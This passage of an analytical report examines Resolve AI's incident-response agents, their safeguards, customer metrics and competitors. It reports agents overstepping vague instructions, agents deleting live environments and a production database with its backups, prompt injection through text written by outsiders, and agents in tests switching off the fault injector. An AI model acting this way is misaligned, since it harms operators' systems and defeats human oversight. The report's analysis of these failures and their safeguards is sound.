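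A policy layer is software that checks each action before it happens. Microsoft's agent refuses all delete commands and all commands for the service that stores passwords and keys, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Google's version also simulates the action first and checks that an open incident justifies it. When the risk looks high, the software sends the decision to an engineer. The risk depends on the circumstances. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous at a regional peak. Engineers can also press a "red button" that pauses everything the agents are doing.

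For the checkout service, a rule could restrict the connection limit to between 10 and 30. This would stop an agent from setting it to 200, and would have stopped the engineer who set it to 2. But rules block only the actions their writers anticipated. A ban on delete commands, for example, does not by itself prevent an agent from reducing a service to zero copies. Companies can also give the model written guidance, but Yin calls that kind of guardrail "best-effort" and warns against treating it as a hard limit.

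Records and reversible changes limit the damage after a mistake. Resolve AI records the agent that proposed an action and the person who approved it, and Yin argues that engineers must also be able to find out why the agent chose it. Undoing the action can be harder than finding it. Google warns that as AI speeds up programming, dozens of other changes may follow a faulty one, so going back to the last good version could also remove a security fix. It recommends building software so that engineers can switch off only the faulty part.

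### When approval becomes a habit

An engineer's approval protects production only if the engineer has the time and information to judge the proposal. Microsoft's sample request to restart an application includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and two buttons, Approve and Deny, but no evidence that the restart would help. A restart would not fix the checkout service. To find that out, an engineer would have to read the agent's report while orders kept failing.

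Frequent requests make this worse, because an engineer who has approved 30 sensible proposals is likely to look less closely at the next one. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission requests. That could mean that users are careless or that most requests are fine.

Suppose 5 out of 100 proposals are harmful. A careful engineer might reject all five and two good ones. A hurried engineer who rejected seven at random would approve more than four of the five harmful ones, on average. Both would have an approval rate of 93%. Resolve AI shows customers their approval rate, but to distinguish careful review from hurried review, they would need to know how many harmful proposals their engineers rejected.

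Google sees the same danger in code review, where large numbers of AI-written changes lead to "reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping". One remedy is to let agents take minor, reversible actions without approval, so that engineers see fewer requests and can read them properly. This works only if the agents stay within what they were asked to do.

### Guessing at unclear instructions

Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 tasks based on documented incidents, software vulnerabilities and the behaviour of real tools. An agent might have to delete a crashing pod, roll back a test release or silence a known alert. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, keeping the system and the correct action the same across the 32. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action (four levels), how exactly it identified the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would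 stay contained or reach shared or production systems (two levels). Descriptions of the target ranged from naming a specific one to phrases such as "the old one", which fit several.

An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command or changing something that belonged to another owner. A program checked for this by comparing the system before and after each run. The researchers had turned off confirmation requests, so an agent could act on a guess without being stopped.

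The five combinations of agent and model crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%, because in many runs the agent asked a question or stopped without changing anything. Ji and colleagues don't mention in their abstract that the higher figures exclude those runs, and neither do Fu and colleagues when they cite the result.

An unclear target did the most harm. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted.

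| Result | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed the wrong thing | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than the task required | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Even when the instructions named an exact target, agents did too much in almost a third of runs, though some of those instructions were still vague about the action. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

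The results were worst on the kind of system Resolve AI works with. Agents did too much in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks such as tidying code or old build files, but in 60% of runs on deployments and traffic and 77% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Settings in those last two groups often affect many services at once. The 77% figure comes from only a few tasks, but one of them is silencing an alert, which Resolve AI's agents also do.

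The models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models may guess less. But the out-of-scope changes in Incident-Arena suggest newer models still have the problem. An agent that responds to alerts also starts with less information than these agents had, since an alert such as "checkout is returning errors" specifies neither an action nor a target. The agent can work out both by investigating well, but a wrong diagnosis will send it to the wrong target.

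The software around a model can make it more likely to ask questions. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, but in only 10.5% inside another agent, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

### Text written by outsiders

Some of the text an operations agent reads comes from strangers. A log may record what a visitor typed into a form, and anyone can write to a support desk. Google's Detectr system looks for signs of outages in social media posts, forums and support messages. A language model receives this text along with its instructions and cannot always tell the two apart. An outsider could therefore write something that leads an agent to a false conclusion or an unwanted action. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Google lists it among the risks of using AI in production.

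An agent with read-only access might blame the wrong service or reveal private data, and one that acts without approval might also change production. Resolve AI separates the model from the program that carries out actions. This limits what a misled model can do, because an engineer must approve its actions, at least under the documented procedure. The model could still convince the engineer to approve a harmful action. A policy layer avoids this weakness because it checks only the action, not the agent's reasons for it.

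Resolve AI also lets customers remove sensitive fields before the Satellite sends data out of their network, and restrict which internet domains the Satellite may contact. By default, it may contact any domain.

### Outages linked to agents

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon's engineers had reportedly let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on (recounted in The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, 2026).

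Amazon rejected that explanation. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and called the event extremely limited. But an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it, so the outage could have required both a bad decision by Kiro and a mistake in its access settings. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that at least two small outages had occurred after engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "entirely foreseeable".

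A case in 2026 did more lasting damage. Ji and colleagues describe an agent at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses depend on. The agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups. The instruction did not confine the agent to the test environment. Limiting its permissions to that environment would have prevented the deletion even with a vague instruction, and keeping backups out of its reach would have made the deletion far less serious.

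None of these cases involved Resolve AI. In both the Kiro and PocketOS cases, the agent reportedly deleted part of a live system, which Resolve AI's documented default permissions would not allow.

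## What customers report

The published tests of diagnosis and repair did not cover Resolve AI's product, so the available figures on how well it works come from the company, its customers and its investors. Resolve AI published the figures for Coinbase, Zscaler and DoorDash, and two of its investors published the rest.

| Customer | Reported change | Starting point | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
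| Coinbase | 72% less time to investigate critical incidents | "Half an hour or more" | Not disclosed |
| Zscaler | 75% less investigation time, 30% fewer engineers per incident | 20 to 30 engineers on a call; investigation time not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DoorDash's advertising business | Up to 87% less time to find the root cause | Two hours | One |
| Salesforce | About 60% less time to resolve, 70% faster sorting of alerts, 30% less investigation time | Not disclosed | "Hundreds" of investigations |
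| Unnamed customers | At least 70% less time to resolve | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### What each figure measures

In February Xanthos reported "a measured 72% reduction in time to investigate critical incidents" at Coinbase and said mean time to resolve had also improved, but gave no number for the latter. According to Resolve AI's *Making the Global Crypto Backbone More Resilient*, the agent now reaches a likely root cause in under ten minutes. The two figures are compatible, since a 72% cut would shorten a 30-minute investigation to about eight minutes. Resolve AI does not disclose the measurement period or how often the likely cause proved correct.

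Resolve AI's home page uses the same percentage differently. It quotes the Coinbase engineer Angelo Marletta as saying the product finds accurate root causes "72% faster than our teams". That seems to compare the agent with the engineers, rather than investigation times before and after Coinbase bought the product. An earlier version of the page had 73% in the same quotation.

More than 100 Coinbase engineers use the product in over 250 sessions a week, or about two and a half each. Many sessions are routine checks, such as whether a jump in traffic comes from a planned test. Engineers evidently find the tool useful enough to return to, but the number of sessions doesn't measure how long incidents last.

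Zscaler has about 120 incidents a month. Resolve AI's *Accelerating Zero-Trust Network Incident Response* credits the product with saving Zscaler thousands of engineering hours a year. That is believable if the 30% figure is right. If 25 engineers would normally join an hour-long call and 30% of them no longer have to, Zscaler saves 7.5 engineering hours per incident, or about 10,800 a year.

The same case study describes a mean time to resolve of 15 minutes for many incidents as a long-term goal, but a Resolve AI webinar page advertises "Sixty-minute resolutions down to fifteen" as something Zscaler has already achieved. The more likely explanation is that someone turned a 75% cut in investigation time into a cut in resolution time, though Zscaler may have reached the goal in the meantime. Zscaler's head of site reliability engineering had presented the 75% as a cut in investigation time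 at a January event, according to Krovvidi (2026).

DoorDash's 87% figure comes from a single incident, described in Resolve AI's *Powering Uninterrupted Ads for DoorDash Advertisers* (2026). The agent found the root cause within 15 minutes, but the engineer on call pursued another explanation and returned to the agent's finding two hours later. The agent therefore did not shorten this incident by 87%. Resolve AI values the 105-minute difference at up to $200,000 in a complete outage, which is what a business with $1 billion in yearly revenue takes in during an average 105 minutes.

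Resolve AI describes four more DoorDash incidents, including one in which engineers needed 40 minutes and the agent took less than a minute. It also reports that the product was twice as accurate as an alternative DoorDash tried, but doesn't give either accuracy figure. The advertising team set out to halve its mean time to resolve. More than a year after the team began using the product, Resolve AI reported "compounding progress" towards that goal but gave no figure.

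Salesforce's figures come from Salesforce Ventures, which introduced Salesforce to Resolve AI while deciding whether to invest. A Salesforce team compared the product with competitors for eight months, and Salesforce became a paying customer. Salesforce Ventures later co-led the April share sale. In Resolve AI's announcement of the sale, a Salesforce executive said that work that once took hours now took "a fraction of the time".

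The three Salesforce percentages are hard to reconcile. With 70% less time spent sorting alerts, 30% less spent investigating, and no change in repair time, the time to resolve could fall by 60% only if sorting alerts used to take up at least three-quarters of the average incident. Either repairs also became much faster, or the percentages describe different sets of incidents.

Greylock's figures are the hardest to assess because it names no customer and gives no method. It reports that customers cut "incident resolution time by 70%+", raised on-call productivity by 75% and saved up to 20 hours per engineer per week. The 20-hour figure is half of a normal working week and may describe one engineer's worst week on call.

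### Investigation time and time to resolve

Suppose an incident lasts 100 minutes and the investigation takes 60 of them (both numbers are invented). A 72% cut in investigation time would shorten the incident by 43%. If the investigation takes only 20 of the 100 minutes, the same cut would shorten the incident by 14%.

The rest of the incident limits how much time faster diagnosis can save. Even with an instant diagnosis, the first incident would still last 40 minutes. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that the same rule applies to AI-assisted work in general, where the part a tool cannot speed up caps the total gain. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers needed 50 minutes to find the original fault. Cutting that time by 72% would have directly shortened the disruption by only about 4%.

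The investigation figure may also leave out some of the time an agent saves. During Zscaler's evaluation, the agent found the cause of a DNS problem more than two hours before engineers opened an incident call. If Zscaler measures investigation time from the start of the call, the figure excludes those two hours.

Wrong diagnoses waste time. Lijo argues that any measure of time saved should be reported with a measure of errors. If an agent saves 43 minutes in 80 out of 100 incidents but misleads engineers in the other 20, delaying them by 30 minutes each time, the average saving is about 28 minutes, but a company that averaged only the successful investigations would report 43.

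### How before-and-after figures mislead

A company can report a shorter average incident time without resolving any incident faster. If half its incidents last 100 minutes and half last 20, the average is 60. If the mix changes to one long incident for every four short ones, the average falls to 36 minutes, a 40% improvement that the agent didn't cause. This could easily happen when a new tool makes it easier to record minor problems as incidents.

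A few long outages can have an even larger effect on the average. Nine incidents of 30 minutes and one of 12 hours average 99 minutes. If all ten incidents in the next quarter last 30 minutes, the average falls by 70%.

Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, used simulations to show that such averages are a poor basis for decisions. In one set, an imaginary product shortened every incident by 10%. The mean time to resolve still got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for three companies, according to a passage quoted in Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*

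In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) simulated a company where half of incidents end within 70 minutes and one in twenty lasts more than nine hours. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, a standard statistical test detected a true 50% cut in duration 97% of the time, a 25% cut 38% of the time and a 10% cut only 9% of the time. So a 60% or 70% fall over hundreds of comparable incidents would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

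The missing incident counts therefore matter, especially when a vendor chooses which customers to present. Suppose 20 customers buy a useless product, and each compares 20 incidents from before the purchase with 20 from after. If their incidents vary as much as Benninghoff's, the customer with the best result will typically seem to have cut the length of a typical incident by about half. With 100 incidents before and 100 after, the best result would typically seem to be a cut of about 28%.

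Customers also improve their operations by means other than Resolve AI's product. In *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time*, Donoghue credits Salesforce's own system of agents with cutting the resolution time of the company's most common major incidents by 70% to 80%. If the Salesforce team that tested Resolve AI's product also benefited from that system, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the gains from both to Resolve AI.

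### One incident investigated twice

Grafana Labs compared its agent with its engineers on the same failure, so differences between incidents could not skew the comparison. A database query written by AI had passed review and testing but overloaded the databases in production. The agent worked in the background while the engineers investigated separately. The agent found the cause in 8 minutes. The engineers took 28 minutes and spent most of that time deciding whether their own release was to blame.

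The comparison is fair to both sides, but it covers only one incident. Grafana Labs also sells the agent, so it has little reason to write about an incident in which the agent blamed the wrong query. The engineers still needed 28 minutes, so the 20-minute lead was only a potential saving. To save that time, they would have had to read the agent's report and believe it, which the DoorDash engineer did not do.

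### Agents in use at other companies

The best field evidence comes from *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that investigates failures in Meta's recommendation and ranking systems but leaves repairs to engineers. When Meta's experts had written diagnostic instructions for the agent, incidents handled with its help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% interval 46% to 58%). Without such instructions, the reduction was between zero and about 10%.

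The interval accounts for chance but not for differences between the incidents. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that staffing, monitoring and the mix of incidents may explain part of the result. The agent named the exact root cause in 45% of the investigations they scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. A 52% saving is possible at that accuracy, because narrowing the search also helps, but a saving that large suggests the assisted incidents may have been easier. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only 15%, perhaps because long incidents involve a lot of waiting.

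At Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, the average time engineers needed to find a root cause fell from 52 minutes to 11.8 after an agent was introduced, according to *KRCA* (2026). This 77% reduction is close to the Coinbase and Zscaler figures, which also concern diagnosis. The agent correctly identified the service and type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents. *Bian Que* (2026) reports that the mean time to resolve fell by more than 50%, but it compares a single month before the agent's introduction with six months after it. Alerts also fell by 75%, so the two periods had very different workloads.

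In a smaller study at AWS, an AI agent usually commented on a new ticket within 36 seconds, but tickets still stayed open for days. The study, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), followed a team of eight engineers through 232 incidents in 17 weeks. In the weekly figures, the average time to resolve automatic alerts rose from 4.2 days in the first eight weeks to 4.7 days in the next nine, and the average for customers' requests rose from 7.8 to 9.6 days. These figures do not support the downward trend that D'Antonio and Xie see. They have no figures from before the team started using the agent, and they wish they had measured the time to diagnosis.

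All four studies describe systems that the companies built for their own use. The studies make large savings in diagnosis more plausible for Resolve AI's customers too, but none assigned incidents at random.

### A trial that would settle the matter

A customer could run the agent on every incident and use software to choose at random whether engineers see its findings. Hard incidents, experienced engineers and other improvements would then be spread by chance across the incidents with visible findings and those with hidden ones. The customer could later check the hidden findings to see how often the agent was right.

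Similar trials have worked. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR, a research organisation, used simulated coin flips to decide, for most tasks, whether programmers could use AI.

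The customer should choose its main measure before the trial starts, because the choice can affect the result. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that programmers were 19% or 24% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, depending on the kind of average. For incidents, a sensible choice is the typical time from detection to recovery, with every incident counted in the group the software assigned it to. Incidents in which engineers ignored a correct finding should be included, because the product saves no time in those. The customer should also count failed repairs and failures that return. A measure of speed would still miss some benefits. In an account published by Resolve AI, the ticket seller Gametime was about to close a review with the wrong conclusion when the agent found the real cause.

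On Benninghoff's assumptions, a trial with 100 incidents in each group would almost certainly detect a 50% cut, and one with about 300 in each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% cut. Zscaler, with 120 incidents a month, could finish the smaller trial in under two months and the larger one in five. Salesforce's evaluation lasted eight months, long enough for either trial at a company with as many incidents as Zscaler. Few companies would agree to withhold the agent's help during their worst outages, but they could exempt those outages from the trial or release the agent's findings after half an hour.

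## Competitors and the case for a specialist company

Traversal's agents do much the same job as Resolve AI's, and Traversal reached a $1 billion valuation nine months after Resolve AI did. AWS, Microsoft and Grafana Labs have agents for this work too, and any company can connect a general coding agent to its own monitoring data. Resolve AI's investors are betting that a specialist can stay ahead of all of them.

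### The investors' argument

AI tools let programmers produce more code, which Lightspeed expects to lead to more services and dependencies, and so more places where something can fail. Repairing those failures takes knowledge of a company's own systems, which often exists only in the heads of its best engineers and is lost when they leave. By this argument, a specialist that collects this knowledge should do better than a general model, which lacks it, and its customers have a reason to stay once it has learned their systems. Lightspeed also expects customers to use the software for more tasks, such as cutting cloud costs and advising programmers.

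The other investors give similar accounts. Greylock quotes Xanthos as saying "we're building faster than we can operate". Salesforce Ventures adds that monitoring tools account for 20% to 30% of spending on infrastructure software, yet an engineer woken at night has to combine information from an average of seven tools by hand.

### More code

Good evidence supports the first step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

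AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and it is not possible to tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

The age of the code also mattered. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. In McKinsey's interview *Resolve AI CEO Spiros Xanthos*, Xanthos says that large companies have yet to feel the full effect of a "tsunami of code", and he expects them to need AI to cope with it. But large companies have a lot of old code, so the increase may be smaller for them.

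### More incidents

When a change causes trouble, programmers often undo it with another change, called a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. They estimate that changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 and reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4. The company also had more developers by the end and produced 3.1 times as many changes overall, so its total number of reverts probably more than doubled.

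Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but He and colleagues cannot tell whether the bugs were new. Over the same period, the share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, which Resolve AI's customers pay to shorten.

Three companies that sell tools to engineering teams have published figures on incidents.

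| Source | Code changes | Incidents | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb, first half of 2026 against 2024 | About 2.5 times as many | 2.3 times as many | Slightly lower |
| Cortex, one year | Up 20% per author | Up about 48% per author | Up 23.5% |
| Faros, low against high AI use | Up 16% per developer | Up 58% | Up 243% |

Honeycomb's figures are the most useful because they are actual counts from one company. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the monitoring company's account of its own engineering team, reports an average of 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than code changes in the first quarter and faster in the second. Over both quarters, they grew roughly in proportion to code changes. Honeycomb has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it attributes to safeguards that keep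 each failure small. The work of handling incidents may therefore have grown less than their number.

Cortex reports that changes per author and incidents per change both rose. Multiplying the two gives the 48% increase in the table.

The figures in Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) come from 22,000 developers, but they are hard to reconcile. If changes rose 16% and incidents 58%, incidents per change should have risen about 36%. The reported rise of 243% would fit only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%. The three figures may come from different sets of teams, since Faros accepted any measure with data from at least six companies. Faros also compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use, so anything else that changed between those quarters could have affected the result.

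*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In the previous six months, 81% had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools. That doesn't show an increase in incidents, because a company whose code mostly comes from AI will have AI-linked incidents even if its software fails no more often than before. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong root-cause diagnosis, which is a problem for anyone selling AI diagnosis.

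More incidents are therefore likely as long as code changes keep multiplying, but better testing could slow the increase. The pass rate for automated checks on companies' main code rose in August 2026 after falling to a five-year low, according to Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026). The choice of coding tool may also help. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 code changes and found that coding agents differed more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality. After monthly code changes at Spotify more than doubled, the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Companies that prevent more failures in these ways have less need for an agent to investigate them.

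### What each competitor controls

An operations agent needs telemetry, code, a record of changes and some knowledge of how the customer works, and no competitor starts with all four.

| Competitor | What it already has | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Software for mapping systems and searching for causes | Customers' telemetry, code and change records |
| AWS (DevOps Agent) and Microsoft (Azure SRE Agent) | The customer's cloud machines, permissions and records of changes to them | Data from other clouds and the customer's own data centres |
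| Grafana Labs and Datadog | The telemetry that customers send them | Code, tickets and telemetry stored with other companies |
| Atlassian | Tickets that describe past problems | Most telemetry |
| Makers of coding agents | Access to code and a place in programmers' daily work | Telemetry and a map of production |

Resolve AI and Traversal both depend on data that other companies store, and some of those companies compete with them.

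Traversal, based in New York, raised $120 million in a round led by Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint Ventures and Khosla Ventures, bringing its total funding to $173 million. According to Dina, the company says its annual recurring revenue has grown ninefold since the start of 2026, but without the starting figure we can't tell how large that revenue is. American Express is a customer and its investment arm took part in the round, so Traversal, like Resolve AI, has a shareholder with another reason to want it to succeed.

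Three of Traversal's founders, including the chief executive, Anish Agarwal, come from research on cause and effect. Two parts of a system often fail together without either causing the other. For example, one change to their settings can slow down both a database and an application. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering* (2026), the software checks each possible cause against the links between services, the order of events and the way failures usually spread. To identify the database as the cause, it would need evidence that the database slowed down before the application did and that nothing else explains both slowdowns.

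Resolve AI's agents look for the same kinds of evidence. The difference may be mostly scale, since Traversal says its software tests thousands of explanations in parallel. With that many explanations, each test needs to be very strict. If 2,000 wrong explanations each had a 1% chance of passing, about 20 would pass in an average investigation, and the software would still have to distinguish the right one from them.

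Traversal reports more than 150,000 investigations in a quarter for over 4,000 engineers, or about three a week for each engineer. Coinbase's engineers use Resolve AI's product at a similar rate. About two-thirds of the use of Traversal's product is for tasks beyond finding root causes, such as judging whether a release is risky. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the agents that join incident discussions in Slack and Microsoft Teams are generally available, while those that sort incoming alerts are in public beta.

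The cloud providers' main advantage is that customers already have contracts with them and run systems on their clouds. Microsoft's agent also works much like Resolve AI's. A company that runs everything on one cloud may see little reason to pay a specialist as well. Xanthos argues in the McKinsey interview that large companies combine several clouds, their own data centres and many monitoring tools, so no single system shows everything. This is probably the best argument for an independent company. But a cloud provider could also connect its agent to outside tools, if it were willing to support its competitors' products.

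Monitoring companies have the telemetry, often years of it. Grafana Labs is both a partner and a rival. Resolve AI's agents read data from Grafana, while Grafana Labs offers its own knowledge graph and an assistant that uses it. If agents become the main readers of telemetry, monitoring companies could charge more for agents' queries or reserve the best access for their own agents. Xanthos told McKinsey that he still believes putting all operational data on one platform improves reliability, but that large companies find the move a huge undertaking. Agents that work with existing tools let these companies avoid that move.

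Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira, could also compete with Resolve AI. Its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents that monitor alerts and sort incidents. These agents would start with access to the tickets where engineers recorded earlier failures.

General coding agents may be the most serious competitors in diagnosing failures. In SREGym, Claude Code diagnosed more failures than Stratus, an agent built for operations, when both used the same model. Coding agents can also use a specialist's map while remaining the tool the programmer works with directly. Traversal sells a connection that lets them query its software. If programmers come to prefer that arrangement, the specialist becomes a supplier to the coding agent's maker, which gains more influence over the price.

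### What customers pay

According to Lightspeed, Resolve AI's annual contracts run from the high six figures into the seven figures. The language model itself costs far less if it investigates only incidents. GPT-6 Astra averaged $3.28 per trial in Incident-Arena, and at that price, investigating Zscaler's 120 incidents a month would cost about $4,700 a year.

A company that builds its own agent also needs people to connect it, test it and keep it working. Two engineers at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier would cost $800,000, about as much as one of Resolve AI's smaller contracts. Buying therefore makes sense for a company that would need several engineers to get the same result, but a company the size of Meta can spread the cost of its own agent over far more incidents.

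### Private knowledge and keeping customers

Private knowledge clearly helps these agents. Diagnostic instructions made a large difference to Meta's agent, and the knowledge graph did the same for Grafana Labs' agent. But neither company needed an independent specialist, because Meta's experts wrote the instructions for an agent Meta had built, and Grafana Labs used its own graph. The knowledge belongs to the customer, and whoever supplies the agent has to persuade the customer's engineers to write it down.

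It is also unclear how much this knowledge discourages customers from switching suppliers. After two years, Resolve AI's software might contain thousands of corrections that a new supplier would have to collect again. But most of the data stays in the customer's own tools, and customers could give a new supplier whatever guidance they wrote themselves. Switching would also be easier if competitors can set up their software in hours, as Resolve AI says it can. Salesforce's eight-month comparison of competing products shows that a large customer is willing to try several before choosing.

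### Resolve AI Labs

Resolve AI announced a research group, Resolve AI Labs, alongside its April share sale. Dhruv Mahajan, who joined as chief AI scientist, leads the group. He previously led post-training for the large Llama models at Meta. Post-training is the further training of a model that has already learned from a large collection of text, usually to make it better at particular tasks.

Resolve AI says the group will develop models for production work, the agents that use them and ways to measure their accuracy. The models are supposed to reason across logs, metrics, traces and the history of changes. According to Resolve AI, before the group existed, investors from Lightspeed and Greylock discussed "proprietary models" for problems that general models can't handle unaided, during a conversation about the February round.

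The April announcement lists synthetic data and simulated environments as training material. Researchers could, for example, break a simulated shop by lowering its connection limit, let a model investigate and attempt a repair, and score the result. Training would then make the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. A simulator can produce thousands of failures with known causes, while real incidents are scarcer and engineers don't always agree on what caused them.

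A model trained in a simulator may learn behavior that works only there. In two older tests, for example, agents could switch off the program that injects the fault. A model rewarded for doing that would learn a trick that is useless in production. Simulated systems are also smaller and tidier than a bank's, where two teams may use the same word for different services.

Data from real incidents would be better for training, but it contains private information, and a customer may not want its failures to improve a model that its competitors also use. Resolve AI says the group will work closely with large companies, whose problems will shape its models and training methods. It does not say in the announcement whether it will train on those companies' telemetry.

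### Custom models against general ones

Xanthos argued in the McKinsey interview that specialised models can be better than general ones on speed, cost or quality. Quality matters most for hard incidents. General models still do badly on slowdowns and database repairs in published tests, but those tests don't show that specialised training would fix this.

Speed is a simpler argument. During the checkout failure, about 40 orders fail every second. A model that reaches the same diagnosis two minutes sooner would save about 4,800 orders, if someone acts on it at once.

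Cost depends on how often the agents run. If a customer has 500 alerts a day and the agent investigates every one at $3.28, the model costs about $600,000 a year, which could use up most of a contract. A small, cheap model that sorts the alerts and passes only the difficult ones to a larger model would remove most of that cost. Sorting alerts may be the most practical use of a custom model, and it fits SiliconANGLE's report that the group's models will specialise in analysing technical data such as error logs and performance measurements.

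Research is expensive too. A hypothetical team of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, before computing costs. At Traversal's recent rate of 600,000 investigations a year, that is about $13 per investigation, four times the cost of a GPT-6 Astra trial. At that volume, savings on model bills alone could not cover the cost of the team, even if the custom model were free to run. To pay for itself, the model would have to win or keep customers by being more accurate or faster, or handle many more investigations.

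The strongest argument against custom models is how quickly general ones improve. In Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 beat its predecessor by 18 percentage points. A specialist company that had spent months improving the older model by that much would only have matched the new one. GPT-6 Sol also did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at a third of the cost.

It is also difficult for an outside company to start from the best general model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models. The company would normally train a model that anyone can download. In SREGym, one such model, Kimi K2.5, repaired about half as many problems as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent. Specialized training would have to close that gap before it gave any advantage, though the gap may be smaller for newer downloadable models.

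Resolve AI can use a general model for reasoning and its own models for narrow, frequent jobs, and replace any of them when something better appears. Rapid progress in general models therefore threatens the Labs' largest ambitions more than the company itself. But Traversal, Microsoft and the customers' own engineers can adopt a better general model too, so it would not give Resolve AI an advantage over them.
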